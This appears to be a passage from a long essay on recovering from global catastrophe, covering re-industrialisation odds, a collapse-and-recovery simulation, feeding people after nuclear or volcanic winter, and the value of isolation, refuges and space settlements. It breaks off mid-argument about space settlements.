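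Baum and colleagues are much less confident about industry, and sketch roughly even odds that a farming society that had lost it would regain it. Industry has arisen only once, in 18th-century Britain, and then spread. China, Greece, India and Rome all had advanced learning and wide trade without industrialising. Economic historians credit Britain's high wages and cheap energy, its scientific culture and institutions, or all of these together. If several rare conditions had to coincide, another society might take a very long time to industrialise. But British methods spread before any other region had time to industrialise independently, so the single case is weak evidence that industrialisation was a fluke.

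Survivors would also have fewer resources within easy reach, because people have already mined the most accessible coal, oil and metal ores. The loss of ores matters less, because much of the metal is still in cities and landfills, often in a more useful form, such as steel beams instead of iron ore. Burnt fuel can't be recovered, so a new industrial society would need more energy from rivers, wind and charcoal. Baum and colleagues tentatively expect each successive civilisation to be smaller than the last, mainly for this reason. MacAskill argues that leaving the remaining easily mined coal in the ground would both limit global warming and preserve a fuel supply for people who might have to industrialise again.

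Knowledge would give survivors an advantage that the first industrialists lacked. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and books in dry places can last for centuries. Survivors would also know that engines, vaccines and electric motors are possible, and could take old machines apart. But an example is not always enough to make a copy. European builders largely lost the ability to make Roman concrete for more than a thousand years, although the Pantheon was still standing. Much of what surgeons and machinists know is also hard to learn from books.

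Estimates of the chance of recovery differ widely. 80,000 Hours' *Civilisation resilience* reports that Rodriguez thinks humanity would have about a 90% to 97% chance of eventually recovering, even if a nuclear war and the resulting nuclear winter killed between 90% and 99.99% of people. According to the page, this could all be mistaken because so little research exists. Rodriguez later became somewhat more worried about lasting stagnation, mainly because extreme warming could make farming difficult for thousands of years.

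High estimates of the chance of recovery are easier to understand if survivors have plenty of time, because they only need to rebuild before something else kills them all. In 2019 Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the long survival of the human genus to argue that the natural risk of extinction is probably below one in 870,000 a year. At that rate, a recovery that took 10,000 years would carry about a 1% risk of extinction along the way. But they could be almost certain only that the annual risk was below one in 14,000, a limit they derived from the survival of our own species. At that limit, the chance of extinction over 10,000 years would be about 51%. A small, weakened population might also face more danger than the average one in the past, and it might survive for 10,000 years without industrialising.

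Writers who rank extinction far above every smaller catastrophe often assume that humanity would fully recover from anything less. Citing the joint paper with Armstrong and others, Baum objects that this assumption "lacks empirical support". This does not show that recovery is unlikely. The even odds for industry and Rodriguez's 90% to 97% are both judgements, and no data exist that could settle which is closer to the truth.

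### Repeated collapse and worse values

A society that recovered would eventually regain the ability to make nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so it could collapse again. If each recovery has a 90% chance of success, the chance of recovering from five collapses in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The chance would be lower if each civilisation used up fuels that the next one needed, but higher if people learned from the ruins to be more careful.

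A second shock could also arrive before recovery from the first was complete. It would be most dangerous to a few thousand people on an island, while larger populations spread over a continent would be much more likely to survive.

Even a full technological recovery could leave the future worse. Nick Beckstead argued in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015) that a severe enough catastrophe might put civilisation on a worse long-term path without killing everyone. He therefore favoured considering extinction and smaller catastrophes together, with artificial intelligence as a possible exception. In his chapter of *How Worlds Collapse* (ed. Miguel Centeno et al., 2023), Haydn Belfield writes that a collapse is unlikely to lead to extinction or a permanent failure to recover, though he does not rule them out. He worries more about which ethical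 and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since these could be much worse than today's.

Kemp's history partly supports this worry. After past collapses, warriors and other ambitious people tried to restore the lost empire, and states built on domination returned. A catastrophe might also favour groups that hoarded weapons and distrusted strangers. But survivors could instead conclude that such states had caused the disaster and build freer ones. Nobody knows which is more likely, so the harm this argument adds to a collapse is uncertain. The argument still affects what to prepare, because a vault of technical manuals might speed up the return of industry without improving the politics of whoever controlled it.

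### A simulation of ten futures

In *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (April 2026), Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis tried to model collapse and recovery quantitatively. They were partly interested in why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations. One possible reason is that such civilisations might be inactive for much of their existence. They simulated ten imagined futures for human civilisation over 1,000 years, running each 200 times with small random variations.

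In the model, a society starts with a stock of resources and uses a fixed amount each year. It collapses when the stock runs out or when a random disaster strikes, and the chance of a disaster is the same every year. The society then loses part of its technology and stays dormant for several decades before restarting with a fraction of its original resources, called the recovery fraction, and the cycle repeats. Blanco and colleagues count a society as active whenever it has resources left.

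The future that Blanco and colleagues call "Living with the Land" shows how the rules work. Its civilisation begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After each 100-year dormant period, it restarts with 10% of the original stock, or 60 units, which last 24 years. Over 1,000 years, it is active for the first 240 and then for six periods of 24, a total of 384 years. This matches the reported average active share of 0.38, the lowest of the ten futures. The table compares it with some of the others.

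| Future | Share of time active | Average number of collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | 1.00 | 0 |
| Transhumanism | 0.99 | None in about two-thirds of runs |
| Deus Ex Machina | 0.91 | 1.5 |
| Ouroboros | 0.87 | About 2 |
| Restoration | 0.57 | About 7.5 |
| Living with the Land | 0.38 | 6.6 |

In most of the futures that collapsed, the recovery fraction and how fast society used up resources affected the results most. By the same arithmetic, "Living with the Land" would be active for 60% of the time if it restarted with 50% of its resources instead of 10%, and for 62% if it used resources half as fast. Halving the dormant period would raise the share only to 48%. If it used no more than 0.6 units a year, its stock would last the full 1,000 years and it would never collapse.

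Blanco and colleagues suggest that reducing resource use may be at least as important as reducing existential hazards. They also link the recovery fraction to real projects such as the Svalbard seed vault in Norway and collections of essential knowledge for survivors. They add that these collections would speed up recovery only if people could find and understand them centuries later.

But the parameters are assumptions. Blanco and colleagues state that their values for the depth of collapse and the speed and extent of recovery "are not based on empirical observation". They gave "Golden Age" and "Out of Eden" no resource depletion and no random disasters, so neither could collapse. "Living with the Land", which they describe as a low-impact society, has the fastest depletion of the ten futures, and this largely explains its poor result. The comparison between resources and disasters also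 depends on the ranges they tested. They varied resource use 25-fold but never raised the chance of disaster above 0.5% a year. In the one future whose baseline was already that high, disasters mattered more than resources.

The model is even less informative about whether recovery would happen at all, because its rules restart every society after a fixed delay. It does not include permanent failure or a population that could fall too low to recover. The share of technology that survives a collapse also has almost no effect on the results, since a society with resources counts as active regardless of its technology.

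## Feeding people after a nuclear or volcanic winter

Survivors of a catastrophe can rebuild only if they have enough to eat, and food has become the most developed test of what resilience could achieve. Researchers began studying it soon after the idea of nuclear winter appeared. *Food Availability After Nuclear War*, a 1980s study of mainly 15 countries with about 63% of the world's people, concluded that food shortages could kill more people than any other effect of a nuclear war. Later studies have examined how many people would starve if governments did little and how many a major government effort could feed.

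### From burning cities to failed harvests

If enough of a city burns at once, separate fires can merge into a firestorm, whose rising hot air carries soot upwards. Sunlight warms the dark particles and the air around them, so the smoke keeps climbing until it is above the rain that would wash it out. Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 reached the stratosphere this way and stayed there for months. But it contained at most 20,000 tons of soot, 1/250 of the smallest amount in the main famine estimates.

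Those estimates come from a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues, who simulated six nuclear wars. With 5 million tons of soot, the world's cropland would cool by up to 1.5°C on average. With 150 million tons, it would cool by almost 15°C. During the last ice age, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than today. Crops ripen more slowly in the cold, so frost is more likely to hit them before they ripen, and the summer monsoons weaken. In the mildest case, the main crops would yield 7% fewer calories over the first five years, a bigger shortfall than any since records began in 1961. In the most severe case, the loss would reach about 90%.

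| Soot (million tons) | Warheads used on cities | Killed directly | Change in food available worldwide | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 27 million | +14% | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 52 million | −6% | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 97 million | −17% | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 127 million | −28% | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 164 million | −37% | 2.5 billion |
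| 150 | 4,400 | 360 million | −77% | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan with increasingly powerful or numerous weapons, and the last row describes a war involving the United States, Russia, China and several American allies. The food figures rest on three assumptions: all international food trade stops, people eat half of the grain now fed to livestock, and each country gives as many people as possible enough food to survive and gives the rest nothing.

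In the first row, 255 million people have no food even though the world has more of it than before the war, because trade has stopped. In the same model, stopping food trade without any war would leave about 5% of the world's people, or 350 million, without enough to eat. Famine after a small war would therefore be largely a problem of distribution. If countries shared food equally, wasted none of it and fed no crops to animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tons of soot, but not with 150 million tons.

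Xia and colleagues' results are too pessimistic in leaving out new crops and new foods, but too optimistic in leaving out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. According to *Resilient foods for preventing global famine* (García Martínez, Behr and colleagues, 2025), yields of the four main staples would fall by 35% to 48% if farmers lost synthetic fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, even with normal sunlight. Damage to the ozone layer would also let in more ultraviolet light. PreventionWeb describes simulations of maize at 38,572 places that included this effect, though it seems to matter much only in the most severe wars.

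### The dispute over soot

All these figures depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. Researchers at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, dispute that the effects would be so severe. Alan Robock, one of Xia's co-authors, and others objected that outsiders could not easily obtain the laboratory's data and code to check the result. The Los Alamos group in turn accused Robock's group of making overly pessimistic assumptions. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, Jehn's submission to the UN panel, adds that the field is small and that many studies reuse the same climate simulations. Agreement among these studies may therefore be much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

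The National Academies' 2025 review committee ran no models of its own and did not say how much cooling each of its scenarios would cause. It identified the least certain parts of the estimates: how much burnable material modern cities contain, how rubble burns, and how much soot rain would remove as the smoke rises. It also thought that a country would more plausibly use about half of its arsenal than all of it. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half the number in the 150-million-ton case. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the National Academies urged researchers at the launch to focus on the range of possible outcomes instead of the extremes.

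Ross (2025) reported in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that scientists were still divided after the review. Brian Toon, another of Xia's co-authors, lectured on the uncertainties at Stanford in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), gives the range of published estimates for deaths in a nuclear war as "from none to Earth's population". The UN panel's report will be the fourth UN study of the subject, according to Pugwash's *NPT side event “Effects of a Nuclear War”* (2026).

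For now, 150 million tons of soot is best treated as a severe test of a food plan, not as the expected result of a war. A plan that works only in the milder cases could still save a great many people.

### Stretching the food that already exists

The quickest response is to eat the crops that now go to animals and fuel. Animal feed takes 36% of the calories in the world's crops, and biofuels and other uses take another 9%. Chickens need about eight calories of feed for every calorie of meat, and cattle need more than 30. García Martínez and colleagues report that if people ate all these crops, the food supply would rise by about 70%, enough to feed four billion more people.

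By that figure, harvests could fall by about 40% before the world had less to eat than it does today, provided that countries shared. But if harvests fell by 90%, people would have only about a sixth of their present supply, even if they ate every crop. Redirecting feed could therefore prevent most of the famine after a small war, but only a little of it after the largest.

Some countries could do far better than the average. Argentina grows enough calories for about 600 million people, but meat and biofuel production leaves only enough for 110 million. In the most severe winter, it could feed almost four times its population if it stopped producing meat and biofuel, but could not feed its own population if it kept producing both as usual.

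High prices would push farmers in this direction anyway, as they did in the Second World War, but some laws would get in the way. In 2022 the United States turned enough maize into fuel to feed 600 million people, and its rules require a fixed volume of biofuel however bad the harvest. García Martínez and colleagues suggest letting the requirement lapse when food prices soar, which would create a "virtual stock" of grain that nobody has to store. The researchers also advise stopping breeding immediately, because slaughterhouses couldn't process all the surplus animals at once. Cattle that live on grass and straw would not compete with people for food, and farmers could get about six times as many calories from such fodder by producing milk instead of meat.

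Stored food would delay shortages. García Martínez and colleagues use a 2014 estimate that world stocks equal about six months' supply, and Jehn cites a 2016 estimate of about nine months. In recent years the grain left at the end of each season has equalled roughly 30% of annual use, or a little under four months' supply. The date of the catastrophe matters too, because northern stocks are close to their lowest in May, before the harvest.

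No plausible stockpile could last through the whole winter. Six months of food spread evenly over five years would meet a tenth of people's needs. Rationing is still worthwhile because without it, people would eat most of the stocks in the first year, when fields still produce some food, and have little left for the coldest years.

### Food that needs less warmth or light

Other foods have to be available before stored food runs out. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Pham, García Martínez and colleagues, 2022) divides the time after a severe nuclear war into three periods of three to nine months each. People would first live on stored food and slaughtered animals, then mainly on potatoes while production of seaweed and sugar from wood grew, and finally on relocated crops, greenhouse crops and protein from bacteria.

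| Source | Earliest large supply | What exists today | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | 6 months | Harvests of about 3 million dry tons in 2012 | High iodine limits how much people can safely eat |
| Sugar from wood and straw | 6 months | Paper mills that engineers might convert | Provides energy but no protein, fat or vitamins |
| Greenhouse crops | 6 to 12 months | Commercial greenhouses | A vast area to build |
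| Bacteria fed on natural gas | About 1 year | Small-scale production for animal feed | Needs new factories and a working gas supply |
| Potatoes, wheat, barley and rapeseed in warmer regions | About 1 year | Ordinary farming of all these crops | Needs seed and fertiliser in new places; yields uncertain |

Seaweed tolerates dim light, and a cooling sea could help it. As surface water cools, it sinks and mixes with deeper water. The National Academies committee expects this mixing to raise nutrients near the surface by about 30% for a time. Wood sugar comes from cellulose, the tough material in plants that people can't digest. Chemical treatment and enzymes break it down into simple sugars. To make bacterial protein, operators feed natural gas to microbes in a tank, then dry the microbes into a powder.

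Pham and colleagues found that mixtures of these foods could supply 2,100 calories a day and most essential nutrients. People might run short of vitamins D, E and K, though the shortages would not necessarily be life-threatening. That conclusion assumes good preparation and access to the whole range of foods. A poor family that could afford only sugar and a little grain would be much worse off.

Every food in the table already exists in some form, but nobody has ever expanded production of any of them at the necessary speed. Most research on them has been modelling and early surveys. Nobody has shown, for instance, how many months a real paper mill would need to start producing edible sugar if spare parts were scarce. Even how well ordinary crops would grow is uncertain, because researchers have not calibrated their crop models for the dim light of a nuclear winter. In early 2026, Pennsylvania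 State University and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) were still running trials of plants grown under such light in chambers. Jehn describes these trials as only a first data point and recommends small field trials next.

### Adding up the responses

*Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, models the combined effect of all these measures month by month over ten years of the 150-million-ton winter. It calculates what share of people could get 2,100 calories a day in the worst month if everyone else got nothing. With no trade and no adaptation, the share is 15%. The table adds the measures one after another.

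| Measures, each added to those above | Without food trade | With food trade |
|---|---|---|
| Less waste; feed and fuel crops redirected within 6 to 12 months | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks, and people fed before animals and fuel | 51% | 69% |
| Relocated crops, greenhouses, seaweed, wood sugar and gas protein | 68% | 109% |

Trade alone would feed 69% of people, about as many as all the new foods would feed without trade (68%). The new foods add 40 percentage points with trade but only 17 without it, because trade lets countries that can make a lot of food send it to those that can't. Without trade, even all the new foods together would leave almost a third of the world, more than 2.5 billion people, with nothing to eat.

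Nigeria has small food stocks and a late growing season, so in the model its people would go hungry in the first six months, before the new foods arrived. Only imports could help them in time.

The 109% in the last cell leaves little room for error. By the same measure, the world now produces about 116% of what people need. Losing one-twelfth of the post-war supply would use up the surplus. Rivers and colleagues left out lost fertiliser, failed banks, frozen water pipes and continued fighting, any of which could reduce the supply by more than that. They also assumed that builders would put up 190 million hectares of simple greenhouses, an area about the size of Mexico. They call their analysis a best case and treat its percentages as upper limits on how many would survive. The result makes it plausible that feeding everyone would be physically and biologically possible, but it doesn't show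 that people would manage it.

### Keeping food moving between countries

Later work on trade is less encouraging. *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski et al., 2025) modelled the food trade network and found that many countries would lose 50% to 100% of their food imports after a severe loss of sunlight. Some of the largest exporters, such as the United States and Russia, would have the worst harvests. Sea ice might also close several important ports.

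Governments would probably make the shortage worse. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, some exporting countries banned rice exports to protect their own people, which raised prices elsewhere and led other countries to do the same. *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production* (2024) reports that a quarter of 77 countries surveyed took steps to increase their food supply during the 2008 crisis. Such steps can reduce a country's own losses, but they can also shift the shortage to other countries.

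Food trade is under strain even without a nuclear winter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Making of a Global Hunger Crisis*, published in November 2026, describes conflicts that simultaneously threaten three sea corridors for fuel, food and fertiliser. Many ships were hit in the Black Sea grain corridor that October. A nuclear war would add failures in finance, power and water. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* projects that these failures would spread far beyond the blast zones even after a limited exchange.

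Still, countries with surplus food would have a strong reason to keep trading, because they would need fuel, medicines and machine parts. Even Australia, which *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) describes as resilient to the widest range of catastrophes, would need imports. Rivers and colleagues argue that governments would be more willing to export if they knew they could produce more food, so preparing to produce the new foods could help protect trade. They want countries to agree before a catastrophe to keep trading, though a frightened government might break such an agreement.

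### What happened after Tambora

The best historical check is the April 1815 eruption of Mount Tambora in Indonesia, the largest ever observed. It put sulphur rather than soot into the stratosphere. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* (Wilson, Valler and colleagues, 2023) reports that land temperatures worldwide fell by about 1.9°C in 1816, known in Europe as the year without a summer. Cold and rain ruined harvests, and the eruption contributed to famines in parts of Europe, India and China. In several countries the worst hunger came in 1817, after people had eaten their stored food.

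Wilson and colleagues also looked at 31 large islands, which the surrounding sea should have kept milder. In 1816 and 1817 the islands did cool about a third less than places at the same latitude 1,000 kilometres inland, but this did not always protect their food supply. Only 12 of the islands have usable records of harvests or prices, and eight of those suffered. People went hungry in Britain, Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland, and all but Iceland had food riots or demonstrations. Japan's main islands and Java show no sign of reduced food production.

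People improvised without knowing the cause of the bad weather. In New England, farmers sold livestock they could not feed, and families ate fish they had previously thought unpalatable. Much of Russia escaped the bad weather, and western European merchants and governments bought its grain through Odessa and the Baltic ports. The grain reached coastal cities much more easily than inland ones. Eastern Switzerland, far from the sea and surrounded by states that restricted exports, had one of the worst famines in Europe.

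The European experience supports the emphasis on trade, but only for a mild winter. Tambora cooled the climate about as much as the smallest war in Xia and colleagues' study, and about an eighth as much as the largest. Russia could help because its own harvest had not failed. In a severe nuclear winter, few countries would have grain to spare.

The risk of a volcanic winter is also a reason to prepare, and it does not depend on the dispute over soot. Eruptions at least as large as Tambora's occur about 1.6 times every thousand years, or a chance of about one in six per century.

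### What preparation is worth

Preparing the new foods looks very cheap for the number of lives it might save. Rivers and colleagues assume that $30 million to $300 million of technical work and planning would allow a reasonably successful start. This excludes the cost of the factories and greenhouses, which people would build only after the catastrophe.

David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, whose 2014 book started research on these foods, published a cost-effectiveness estimate in 2016. They put the chance of a 10% fall in world food production at about 1% a year, and expected such a fall to kill about 500 million people. They calculated that planning, research, development and training would save between 1 million and 300 million lives on average. Even at the upper end of their cost range, saving a life would cost $400, compared with several thousand dollars for the most effective health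 charities.

The weakest input is the death toll. The world feeds 36% of its crop calories to animals, so people could make up for a 10% shortfall by redirecting less than a third of the feed. If high prices caused that shift without any planning, new foods would save far fewer than 500 million people. Some poor people might be unable to pay those prices and would still starve, but cash or food aid might help them more than a sugar factory would.

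The value of preparation depends heavily on what governments would do without it. Suppose, for illustration, that preparation costs $300 million and stays useful for 20 years, with a 4% chance of a severe loss of sunlight in that time. If preparation would then save 100 million people, the expected number of lives saved is 4 million, at $75 each. If governments would have saved all but 1 million of those people by improvising, the cost rises to $7,500 a life. If a severe loss of sunlight is also ten times less likely, it rises to $75,000.

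Most of the people who make these estimates have a stake in them. Denkenberger helped to found ALLFED, and all but one of the researchers on the study by Rivers and colleagues worked there. The figures may still be right, and the researchers state many of the limits themselves. But few people without ties to ALLFED have tested the costs or the start-up times, and a funder should want an independent check before relying on a figure as favourable as $400.

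Preparation would probably help most with the responses that are slowest to improvise. Farmers and families redirected food after Tambora without a plan, but no one is likely to improvise a gas-protein factory in a few weeks. Food stocks may last four to nine months and the new foods need six to twelve, so saving even a few months could determine whether the new foods arrive before stocks run out. Converting one paper mill as a trial would show how long conversion takes, which is now only an assumption in both the food models and the cost estimates.

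## Isolation: islands, closed borders and refuges

Isolation can protect people in a pandemic, when contact between countries would spread the disease. After a nuclear winter, it can leave them worse off, because contact would save lives by letting countries with spare food feed the others. The value of isolation therefore depends on how the harm spreads and on whether survivors elsewhere can still help.

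### Why separate groups can outlast their parts

Some species of butterfly live in small groups in separate meadows. They fly poorly, and a storm or a plant disease can easily wipe out a whole group. Yet the species persists, because the wind occasionally carries butterflies into an empty meadow, where they start a new group. Ecologists call such a set of linked groups a metapopulation. In the simplest model, the share *p* of meadows with butterflies changes at the rate:

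dp/dt = c × p × (1 − p) − e × p

Here *e* is the rate at which each group dies out, and *c* is the rate at which each group sends out colonists. Colonists start a new group only if they land in an empty meadow. If *c* is greater than *e*, the share of occupied meadows settles at 1 − e/c. Otherwise it falls to zero and the species dies out.

The same arithmetic applies to people. Suppose humanity lives in ten separate regions, each with a 1% chance per year of losing its entire population. Surviving regions sometimes send settlers to one of the ten at random, which changes nothing if people still live there.

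| Contact between regions | Average time until all ten are empty |
|---|---|
| None | 290 years |
| Each surviving region sends settlers every 200 years | 370 years |
| Each surviving region sends settlers every 20 years | 89,000 years |
| As above, with a 0.1% yearly chance of a shock that empties every region | 990 years |

Resettlement helps a great deal when it happens faster than collapse, but little otherwise. Even a small chance of a shared disaster cancels nearly all of the gain, and closer contact makes shared disasters more likely, since a ship that carries settlers can also carry a disease. A moderate amount of contact is best, as it was for Holling's mites, which survived once barriers slowed their movement.

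*Mitigating x-risk through modularity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this model to extinction ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It proposes making catastrophes less likely to strike every part of humanity at once, rather than making them rarer, and trying to keep resettlement faster than collapse. According to the post, this should help against asteroids, very large eruptions, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, but probably not against a hostile AI system or an exploding star.

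The post recommends starting from a particular danger instead of a favourite project such as a colony on Mars. For each danger, planners would imagine the cheapest "safe city". The city and the outside world should each be able to survive a catastrophe that happens in the other. A city safe from pandemics would admit few people or goods and might earn its income from software instead of tourism. A city safe from nuclear winter could leave its borders open, but it would need food that grows without sunlight and diplomatic relations good enough that nobody would attack it. No single city would have to survive every catastrophe, provided that survivors had time to resettle the empty places before the next one.

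However, designing for known dangers leaves out unknown ones. The post mentions this limitation only in a footnote, and a commenter objected that unforeseen dangers may account for much of the total risk. The model also measures only whether humanity survives. In the third row of the table, the species lasts 89,000 years, but an inhabited region still loses its whole population about once a century.

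### What Covid-19 showed about islands

The Covid-19 pandemic let researchers compare places that could close themselves off with places that could not. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (Boyd, Baker and colleagues, 2025) covers 193 countries and other self-governing territories. It uses excess deaths, the number of deaths above what earlier trends predicted, adjusted for differences in age. Excess deaths don't depend on each government's own count of Covid-19 deaths.

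| Group | Number of places | Excess deaths per 100,000 people, 2020–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Islands | 48 | 64.8 |
| Everywhere else | 145 | 194.3 |
| Places that pursued exclusion or elimination | 5 | −2.1 |
| All other places | 188 | 166.5 |

Exclusion means keeping the virus out, and elimination means ending every outbreak until no local transmission remains. The five places were Australia, China, New Zealand, Singapore and Taiwan. Their negative figure means slightly fewer people died than in normal years. Earlier studies had also counted Iceland, Japan and South Korea as elimination countries, but Boyd and colleagues judged that these three had only suppressed the virus. Leaving them out did not obviously make the result look better, since Iceland and Japan also had fewer deaths than expected.

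Wealth explains part of the gap. The 24 countries of Western Europe averaged 27.4 excess deaths per 100,000, less than half the islands' average, although most of these countries never banned all foreign arrivals. Sub-Saharan Africa averaged 311.7, although nearly every country there imposed such a ban. Compared with the high-income countries, which averaged 27.8, the five elimination places had about 30 fewer excess deaths per 100,000, not 169 fewer.

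Boyd and colleagues therefore adjusted for income and looked at how long each place banned all foreign arrivals. Among islands that had such a ban, those that kept it longer had fewer deaths, with a correlation of −0.62. On the mainland the correlation was only −0.13, which could easily be due to chance. Closing borders earlier made no clear difference on islands or elsewhere.

When the researchers also adjusted for government corruption, which they could do for only 19 islands, the length of the ban no longer had a statistically significant effect. Less corrupt governments may have run better quarantines, or they may have reduced deaths in other ways while also keeping borders closed. Nineteen cases are too few to distinguish a weak effect from none. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a country that had kept the virus out had more reason to stay closed than one where it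 was already spreading.

Islands could also succeed without a complete ban. The nine that never imposed one averaged 27.5 excess deaths per 100,000, compared with 42.3 for islands with long bans and 102.8 for those with short ones. Barbados, for example, let travellers in but quarantined them, and had fewer deaths than expected.

Closed borders may partly substitute for a strong health system. Boyd, Baker and Wilson, in *The Global Health Security Index*, report that mainland countries with better scores for pandemic preparedness had fewer deaths, while on islands the scores made no meaningful difference. Some of the same researchers used the same source of death estimates, so this isn't independent confirmation. Summers, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *A proactive Covid-19 response associated with better health and economic outcomes*, compared only rich island countries, which is fairer.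 Here too, exclusion and elimination could produce better results than suppression. New Zealand took the earliest and most active measures and had the lowest median level of restrictions, which suggests that closing the border can allow people more freedom within the country.

The economic evidence is less clear. Boyd and colleagues found no consistent link between border closures and growth across all countries, but among the richest third, countries with the longest bans grew more slowly than those with shorter ones.

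Places that are not islands can also isolate themselves. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a case study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who argue that China and Western Australia both served as refuges during the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. China has land borders with 14 countries, and Western Australia is joined by land to the rest of Australia. Both had governments that could control who entered, and both kept trading.

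### What a deadlier disease would change

These studies cover deaths only through the end of 2021, so they leave out the wave that followed when China abandoned its policy a year later. Isolation mainly postponed infection, and the delay was valuable because vaccines arrived in the meantime. New Zealand began mass vaccination in February 2021 and lifted its full ban on arrivals a year later. Its total deaths since the start of the pandemic stayed below the expected number until April 2023. If nobody could make a vaccine, a country might have to stay closed for many years or eventually accept the disease.

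Quarantine would also have to work better. Australia and New Zealand had repeated leaks from their quarantine hotels, and they ended the resulting outbreaks with testing and lockdowns. If one arrival in 10,000 got through quarantine while infectious, a country that admitted 1,000 people a week would have about five leaks a year on average, and would almost certainly have at least one. If it admitted 20 a week, the chance of a leak in a given year would be about 10%. With a disease that killed a third of the people it infected, even one leak might be too many, so a government might have to stop nearly all travel.

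A terrifying disease would make people more willing to obey such rules, but it could also stop the work that an isolated country depends on. Ships kept delivering fuel, food and medicines during Covid-19. Jehn and colleagues consider a pandemic so deadly that huge numbers of people stop going to work, which could shut down power grids and industry. An island that kept the disease out could then still run short of diesel.

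### Refuges built for the purpose

Closing a border protects people only if it closes before the disease arrives. Jebari proposed permanently occupied underground refuges because people fleeing to an ordinary shelter could bring in an unnoticed infection. Each refuge would hold about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40. The state would draft them at random, like jurors, and replace them every year or so. New arrivals would first spend at least a few weeks in quarantine.

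The refuge would need decades of supplies, a small nuclear reactor, indoor farms, fish tanks, and tools and manuals for restarting industry. It could also store frozen embryos to add genetic variety. The occupants could seal the doors from inside, and the state would keep the location secret. Jebari worried that people might leave too early to look for their relatives, so he suggested a temporary automatic lock or a rule that a majority must agree to open the doors. He admitted that nobody knows which would work, and he expected the first years of ordinary occupation to provide evidence.

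The yearly changeover is a weak point. If a disease spread undetected for three months and its carriers showed no symptoms during a one-month quarantine, there would be about a one-in-six chance that a changeover exposed the refuge to it. Several refuges that changed crews in different seasons would be much safer, because one disease would be unlikely to enter them all. They would also shelter more people, which matters because 150 is near the bottom of the range of published estimates for a viable population.

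Jebari compared the cost of a refuge with that of an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a crew of 155 and which he priced at $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, a refuge would cost far less than a Moon colony of 80 people, which he estimated would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run. The Moon figure is very rough because he multiplied the estimated cost of a four-person base by 20, but even a big error would not close the gap.

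Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, set a stricter standard they call surface-independence, in which a refuge can support itself without any contact with the surface. This would protect its occupants from the catastrophe and from desperate or hostile survivors, but it creates difficult engineering problems. For example, rock carries heat away slowly, so warmth from machines, lamps and bodies would build up underground. They suggest removing the heat through networks of pipes, or building in ice or near running groundwater. They also propose making food chemically to reduce the need for underground farms.

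In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Nick Beckstead, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, doubted that such refuges would add much. He pointed out that submarine crews, remote peoples who avoid outsiders, and existing government and private shelters already serve this purpose to some extent. He also argued that in many catastrophes, either plenty of people would survive elsewhere or the people in refuges would die too. After a food crisis or social collapse, a few hundred extra survivors would add almost nothing to the world's stock of people, supplies and skills.

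Beckstead's argument about size is strong, because a refuge saves humanity only in the narrow range of events that kill all or nearly all people outside it but spare those inside. His argument about existing refuges is weaker. A missile submarine usually carries food for about three months, and its crew has no training in farming. Remote peoples can feed themselves indefinitely, but they could be very vulnerable to a new disease, and their descendants might take thousands of years to develop industry. Beckstead thought that isolation and coordination were the most promising things a purpose-built refuge could add. No submarine or remote village now provides a trained group with a plan that would already be isolated when a pandemic began.

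Turchin and Green (2019), in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, list converted nuclear submarines among the most cost-effective refuges, which suggests adapting what already exists as a compromise. Research stations on remote islands could also be adapted, since they already have buildings, power and landing places, but they are exposed to the air and sea and so are not surface-independent.

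Some biosecurity specialists favour a simpler shelter against engineered diseases. Fans push filtered air into an ordinary building and keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks out through the gaps instead of in. Hospitals protect patients with weak immune systems in much the same way. Such shelters could hold far more people than a few bunkers, which makes them useful for saving lives as well as preventing extinction. But they depend on electricity and spare filters, and the people inside would need food deliveries.

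### When a settlement in space would be worth it

A settlement on Mars would be farther from most earthly disasters than any bunker, but it would protect humanity only if it became able to survive without Earth before the catastrophe. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) illustrates the effect of delay by assuming a 1% chance that some event wipes out Earth's population within a century, and a settlement with a 90% chance of carrying on alone. A settlement that was independent today would reduce the risk of human extinction by 0.9 percentage points, compared with only 0.63 points for one that took 30 years to become independent.

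He then compares the settlement with prevention or with refuges on Earth. Leaving aside other benefits such as scientific discoveries, the settlement is the better choice only if:

V × P × (q − a) > extra cost of the settlement

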